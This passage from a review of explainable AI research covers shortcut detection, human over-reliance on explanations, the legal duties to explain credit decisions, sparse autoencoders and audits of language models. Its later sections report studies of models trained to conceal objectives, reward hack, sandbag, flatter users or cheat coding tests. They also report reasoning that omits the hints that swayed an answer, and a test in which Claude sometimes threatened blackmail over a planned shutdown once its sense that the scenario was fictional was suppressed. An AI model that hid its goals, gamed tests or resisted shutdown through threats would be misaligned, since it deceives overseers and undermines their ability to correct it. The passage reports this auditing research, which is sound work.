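Some recent tools search for possible cues and leave people to judge the results. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method for trained image models that needs no labels for the suspected cue. It splits the model's internal responses into components and uses gradients to identify those that may represent a shortcut. Suppressing these components substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on two standard datasets, one of birds on land and water and one of celebrity faces. Researchers already know the shortcuts in these datasets, so they can check the method's results, but the tests provide little evidence of how well it would work on an unknown shortcut.

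*UNMASK* (2026) automatically searches for shortcuts in text classifiers and tests them directly. After proposing a shortcut, the software uses language models to write altered versions of a text and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The same kind of edit confirmed that the horse classifier relied on the tag.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that match pictures with words, without needing labels or a particular task. In a collection of face photographs, it found 20 properties that made a picture noticeably more or less likely to match the word "person" in at least one model. One model favoured pictures of smiling people and of Asian men and women. The researchers tested the associations on a second collection of faces to check that they came from the model rather than from one set of photographs.

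With such tools, people judge whether a proposed cue is a fault instead of having to notice the cue themselves. Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual behaviour in a medical model may be a valid rule that it rarely uses, so a specialist often has to inspect the pictures. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods. To test whether a list of proposed cues helps, researchers would have to give it to people who do not know the planted shortcut and compare them with people who have only heat maps or test results.

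### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few explainable AI papers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people. The researchers read these, removed 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original total.

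The true share is probably higher. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so it could miss papers that used only "user study", a common name for such experiments. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. The reviews covered different sets of papers, but in both, most researchers had not tested their explanations on people.

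Many of the 128 studies would also reveal little about shortcuts. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. In many, participants judged only whether an explanation seemed explainable or whether it was better than an obviously poor alternative. A plausible but unfaithful heat map could do well on both measures.

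## Do explanations improve decisions, and who uses them?

A doctor or a loan officer using a finished model has to decide whether to follow its recommendation about one case, and is rarely looking for faults in the model. DARPA's programme aimed for explanations that would help such users accept good advice and reject bad advice. In controlled experiments, explanations have often led people to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

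Researchers call it over-reliance when someone follows wrong advice, and under-reliance when someone rejects right advice. Suppose a person chooses between two answers with a model's help. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person accepts a share *r* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, then:

Accuracy = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · (1 − *w*)

If the model is right 84% of the time and an explanation raises both *r* and *w* by 5 percentage points, accuracy rises by 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4 points. The person now catches fewer of the model's mistakes, but the explanation would look like a success in a study that reports only average accuracy.

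### A transparent model and its large errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression that used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. All of them saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for nearly all of these, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

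The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, people made the model's estimates less accurate by adjusting them.

The test also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the amount added per bathroom stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

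The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those using the transparent version no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people using the transparent model again did worse, but with the message there was no significant difference between the groups.

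The participants saw the model's actual weights, so unfaithful explanations cannot be to blame here. The experiments do not count against readable models in general, because they used one simple model, members of the public and a few deliberately strange apartments. Transparency helped the people examining the model more than those using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that they could invent the strange apartments only because they could read the weights and see where the model would fail.

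### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the models in these studies were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their scores.

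Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 online workers. Two tasks were to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the third was to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Whenever participants had a model's help, they saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. LIME chose which words to highlight in the reviews, and one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers to the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct decision.

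On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when the model showed only its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted words in favour of its answer. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

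The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear errors taught participants to be careful.

Even highlights chosen by a person did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate than LIME's highlights did. The researchers also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their decisions were no more accurate overall, perhaps because people who doubted the model's answer did not necessarily know the right one.

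*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People who saw only the predictions showed some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

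### Doctors and biased advice

The medical audits described earlier raise the question of whether a doctor would notice from a heat map that a model had learned a shortcut. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

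Participants first assessed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heat maps as well. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided level of 73.0%.

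| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave more than a third of the harm.

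Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the researchers considered the faults in these heat maps obvious and had expected participants to notice them. For patients over 80, for example, the maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The study used an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their profession. Doctors responsible for real patients might examine the maps more carefully, or they might have less time to do so.

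Other medical experiments have also found small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added, but the improvement from adding the heat map was not significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, participants found the model and its explanations useful, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

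A more favourable result comes from *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. However, all the advice in that study was correct, so an explanation could help simply by persuading people to follow it. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice would have different consequences.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

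Overall, people with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

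Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how to divide work between people and AI. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the experiments they compared differed in many other ways. The analysis also grouped every kind of explanation together, so a useful kind could have gone unnoticed.

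The same researchers have since published a larger analysis restricted to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35).

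This time, people gained more from AI that provided explanations. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, since studies with explanations may differ in other ways, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so a persuasive explanation from an AI that is better than its user would produce the same pattern even if it did not help anyone recognise errors.

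### When checking is worth the effort

Some researchers reply that the disappointing results come from the tasks and not from explanation as such. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain from it. In simplified form, a person checks when:

Chance that the advice is wrong × value of correcting it > effort of checking

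An explanation helps only if it reduces the effort of checking the AI's answer. In many earlier experiments it did not. For example, reading an explanation of a comprehension question took about as much effort as answering the question, so participants had little reason to read it closely.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI by having 731 people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, where solving the task alone took more effort, explanations reduced over-reliance. Making the explanations easier to follow and paying more for correct answers also reduced it. People were willing to pay more for explanations when they were easier to understand or the task was harder.

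This is good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable. But people can check a route through a maze by following it to the exit, and few explanations in real-world use can be checked so directly. A heat map on an X-ray shows where a model found its evidence, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the model is right.

Another approach forces people to think before they accept a system's advice, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures made people follow wrong advice less often, but also right advice, which cancelled much of the benefit. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose an interface by customer satisfaction might choose a worse one.

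The form of the explanation may also matter, but *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) notes that comparisons of formats have given contrasting results. It cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which showing similar examples improved decisions when the AI was right, while scores for individual features tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 people. They understood and trusted explanations more when these were altered images showing what would have changed the prediction than when they came from LIME or relevance propagation. The participants were not medical experts, and people who understand an explanation do not necessarily make better diagnoses.

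Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct medical test of explanation format in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A control group had no help, and the others received GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the plain diagnosis.

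Part of this gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. That restriction also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

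Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explained reasoning helps doctors correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong advice offer little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.6% of cases if it was a plain diagnosis, 30.4% if it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 80.0% if it was a list of possible diagnoses. The wrong answers came from different cases in each format, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but the list seems to have misled radiologists most, even though it resembles how doctors normally work.

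### Who uses explanations in practice

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Most of the organisations that used explanations did so internally, to help engineers debug models rather than to inform the people the models affected. This makes sense given the experiments, because engineers, unlike patients or loan applicants, can test what an explanation suggests.

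Engineers can misread explanations too. Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). The participants used SHAP and the kind of additive model that revealed the asthma error. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Some took the mere existence of a graph as a sign that the model was ready to use.

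More recent evidence also comes mainly from people who build or study models. The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues shows that they still use feature attribution, but it does not show whether the explanations led anyone to change a model or a decision.

In medicine, demand for explanations is better documented than their use. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which combines many interview studies, found that clinicians considered explanations crucial, particularly when an AI disagreed with them, though some clinicians did not, pointing out that doctors often cannot explain their own diagnoses either. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM high ratings for being understandable and trustworthy. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians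 who had heat maps still followed biased advice, so high ratings are weak evidence that the maps are safe to rely on.

### What the law requires

Lenders have to explain some decisions whether or not explanations improve them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons given must be the ones that led to the decision, and the rule has no exemption for complicated models.

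Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as one motive for research on readable models. The regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and on 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means. The case concerned an Austrian mobile-phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

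The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be understandable, so handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling the customer how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

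Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a further right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The industry association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Unlike the data-protection rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when an employee makes the final decision.

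The start date of this right is less clear. Fazlioglu, a researcher at the privacy association IAPP, reports that the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July. They postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

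Article 86 is outside the chapter with the main high-risk duties, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until the postponed rules take effect.

### Whether a feature attribution would be enough

Feature attribution comes closest to meeting the American duty, because a list of the features that most lowered an applicant's score looks much like a list of main reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B even describes a similar calculation. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified. Here is an invented example:

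| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 30 |

This person's largest shortfall is 20 points for payment record when compared with all applicants, and 25 points for existing debt when compared with those who only just qualified. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, although they give different main reasons. If a model simply adds up points and the Shapley calculation ignores correlations between factors, each shortfall is that factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed. SHAP can therefore produce acceptable reasons for such a model.

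The law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a decision, but LIME and SHAP may disagree about which factors matter most in a complex model. A lender that chose between them for convenience could not be sure it had given the actual reasons. An additive model avoids much of this problem because its terms add up exactly to the score.

The European court's suggestion is harder to follow with attribution scores. A customer may want to know whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably show how a complex model's output responds to a change in one input. The company can answer the customer more directly by changing the debt, running the model again and reporting the result, for instance that the application would have succeeded with €2,000 less debt.

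An attribution could help a lender identify the main elements of a decision for an Article 86 explanation, but it doesn't show the system's role. The lender would also have to say whether the model made the decision or only advised an employee, and whether that employee could overrule it.

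## What can explanation methods find in large language models?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. Feature attribution can score the words of the prompt for their influence on any single token, as it can score the inputs to a diagnosis or a credit decision. But a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer produce 500,000 scores for the prompt and another 124,750 for earlier parts of the answer.

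Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem, because many tokens only serve grammar or phrasing. Suppose a model assesses a job application in three paragraphs and ends with "reject". The scores for "reject" may go mainly to the critical sentences just before it, so the reader learns little about why the model wrote those sentences. The cause may also be a habit from training that the reader can't identify from any particular word in the prompt.

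Researchers have therefore looked for explanations in two other places. Some study the model's internal calculations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Others examine the model's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working towards an answer.

### How mechanistic interpretability separated from XAI

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image models. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which had met growing scepticism after criticisms such as the randomisation test. The aim was to reverse-engineer a network, as a programmer might work out the source code of a compiled program.

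A typical result describes a circuit, a group of components that together produce one behaviour. For example, a language model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some components locate an earlier "A" and others copy the token that followed it. A mechanistic explanation, in the strict sense, requires researchers to change such components and measure the effect on the output. Researchers applied the same logic when they pasted the horse tag into a photograph of a car, but they changed the input rather than the model's components.

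The new field moved to language models in 2021. Language researchers had studied the insides of neural networks since about 2016, but many of the newcomers came from outside language research, drawn in by concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

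Mechanistic interpretability now differs from the rest of explainable AI more in its community than in its methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the field has returned to gradient-based attribution, although Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to set the field apart from that method. Its researchers also use attention maps, now more often with causal checks, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. Early studies of probes often lacked proper comparisons, and some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Claims about sparse autoencoders later suffered from the same lack of proper comparisons.

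### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation. Single numbers in this list are as hard to interpret as single units in an image network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a combination of a few features, chosen from a much longer list. Researchers use it in four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place in the network.
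2. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from as few features as possible.
3. Find the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and label the feature with what they have in common.
4. Switch the feature off and measure how the model's output changes.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the reconstruction as:

*x* = Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) · *vᵢ* + *b* + *ε*(*x*)

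Here *x* is the activation, *vᵢ* is the direction that represents feature *i*, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is how active the feature is. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and *ε*(*x*) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises:

Loss = reconstruction error + *λ* · Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)

The second term penalises total feature activity, so most features stay at zero. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three features: "female" (1, 0), "hospital" (0, 1) and "nursing" (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the activation as 2.2 of "female" plus 1.6 of "hospital", for a total activity of 3.8, or as 2 of "nursing" plus 1 of "female", for a total of 3. The second description has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Switching off "female" then leaves only the nursing part, (1.2, 1.6).

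Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers, but their reconstruction still missed 1% to 15% of the variance. A shortcut could lie in the missing part.

A feature's label can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, even though its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The fourth step guards against mistaking an active feature for one that affects the output.

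Switching off thousands of features one at a time would take thousands of runs. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate each feature's effect from gradients:

Effect of switching off feature *i* ≈ −*fᵢ* · ∂*m*/∂*fᵢ*

The quantity *m* is whatever the researchers want to explain, such as the model's error on the right answer. Where this estimate is inaccurate, they apply integrated gradients to internal features instead of pixels, averaging gradients over ten steps between each feature's actual value and zero.

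### Removing a gender shortcut

Marks and colleagues used these features to remove a shortcut from a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier was a simple linear model that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the profession perfectly, as snow had predicted wolves in the snow classifier.

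Their method, SHIFT, first identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions. The researchers inspected the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one that promoted words associated with women. They switched off these 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

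| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept-based alternative | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On this test, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT got the classifier close to that rate. Retraining it on the original biased biographies, in which gender predicted every answer, brought its overall accuracy level with that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Unlike most repairs of image models, SHIFT needed no examples that break the correlation and no labels for the cue.

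This result depended on sparse features. The researchers tried to repeat the procedure with individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to suppress, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Their experiment does not fully test this, because the people who judged the features had planted the shortcut. Someone who did not suspect gender might have kept a feature for "she" as a normal part of a biography. The experiment also used only two professions and one small model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the test with autoencoders specialised for the subject and reported a further 1.7% improvement in profession accuracy, but used the same known shortcut.

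### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained some probes on the most relevant SAE features and others directly on the model's activations. For each dataset, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, first from the activation probes alone and then from both kinds.

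An SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new test data. They also gave no meaningful benefit when training data were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. When the inputs changed, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

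The features did reveal a shortcut in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature separated the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Like the word habits in SNLI, this difference was an artefact of the dataset.

The researchers could have made the same discovery with an ordinary probe. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. They note that SAE features still have a practical advantage because public libraries of labelled features exist. SAE features can also separate several cues that an ordinary probe would combine into one direction.

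Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are phrases designed to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe limited to one SAE feature could not fit even the training data, and one with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

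Here too, SAE features quickly exposed a fault in the data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues fixed this before their main comparison. They say the fix may have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. They also say they could probably have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time.

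The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, but to keep using them to investigate puzzling behaviour. Other researchers continued to develop the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included work on a new variety of SAE.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

A model audit is a harder test, because the auditors do not know what they are looking for. In a 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify the objective. It involved reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the developers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

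The 2025 study used two techniques that need no access to the model's internal activations. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other gives it plain text to continue, without the usual conversation format. Either can reveal information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant. In a separate exercise that year, auditors could not use inputs and outputs alone to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

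Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people cannot repeat the search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

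| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote the varied prompts. Without this help, the first three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agent used them too little. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average for any type of model, but they did help in particular cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because the agent saw features about regulation and asked about it. Two of the prompting tools, however, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

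The agent sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. People looking at heat maps in the dog-breed study had a similar difficulty.

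Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the type of training that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. All 56 models acquired their behaviour through brief, targeted training, which may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually during normal training. The results may therefore overstate how well audits would work on real systems.

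*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model put its planted bias into words and how well an auditor could identify the bias from the model's text alone. Audits that rely on text alone therefore work best on models that write down what influences them.

### Whether written reasoning mentions the real cause

A language model generates its chain of thought in the same way as any other text. The chain of thought reads like a plain-language explanation of the answer, but it may leave out some of what affected that answer.

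Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a suggestion such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the suggestion. As with the planted shortcuts in film reviews, the researchers know which cue a faithful explanation should include. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 as evidence that written reasoning can omit information that affected the answer.

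Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often 12 publicly available reasoning models acknowledged hints that they had followed. These models write "thinking" text before their final answer, and users may see only the answer. Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. The final answer did not mention the hint in more than half of them, and in 11.8% of them neither the thinking text nor the answer did.

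The results depended heavily on the model and the type of hint. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both the thinking text and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint involved unethical information, they acknowledged it only in the thinking text 62.7% of the time.

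*Lie to Me* (2026) found a similarly wide gap for GPT-OSS-120B, with 93.0% of its thinking texts and none of its answers mentioning hints. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. The paper also found that models were less faithful about hints based on social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. This is compatible with Young's result for the professor, because mentions of social-pressure hints could be rarer overall but more likely to be repeated in the answer.

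A model can mention a hint but choose the hinted option for another reason, so an acknowledgement does not prove that the hint changed the answer. If the model does not mention the hint, its reasoning may still be faithful, because it might have made the same mistake without the hint. Comparing answers with and without the hint helps to separate these possibilities.

*Thought Branches* goes further by cutting the reasoning off at different points and having the model complete it many times from each. Suppose 30% of the completions that start after the second sentence reach the hinted answer, and 80% of those that start after the third do. The third sentence then strongly influenced the answer, even if it never mentions the hint. A gradual rise would suggest instead that the hint had a small effect on many sentences.

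### Words the model has not written

A model's activations might contain something important that its text leaves out. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to look for such content, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

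The method starts with the gradient of the network's final activation with respect to an earlier one. It averages this over later positions in the text and over 1,000 varied prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, later position) / ∂*h*(chosen layer, current position)

Word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here *h* is the activation, "norm" rescales it, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for each token. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts matters because a gradient from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with the way one sentence uses that word.

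The researchers tested the readings by editing the patterns behind them. When Anthropic's model Claude completed the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. This is strong evidence that the model used the pattern. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on another model.

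Anthropic also used the lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it processed the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, a cue that the test itself supplied, as with Clever Hans. The suppression could have disturbed other parts of the model's processing, so the result doesn't establish how the model would behave in a real situation.

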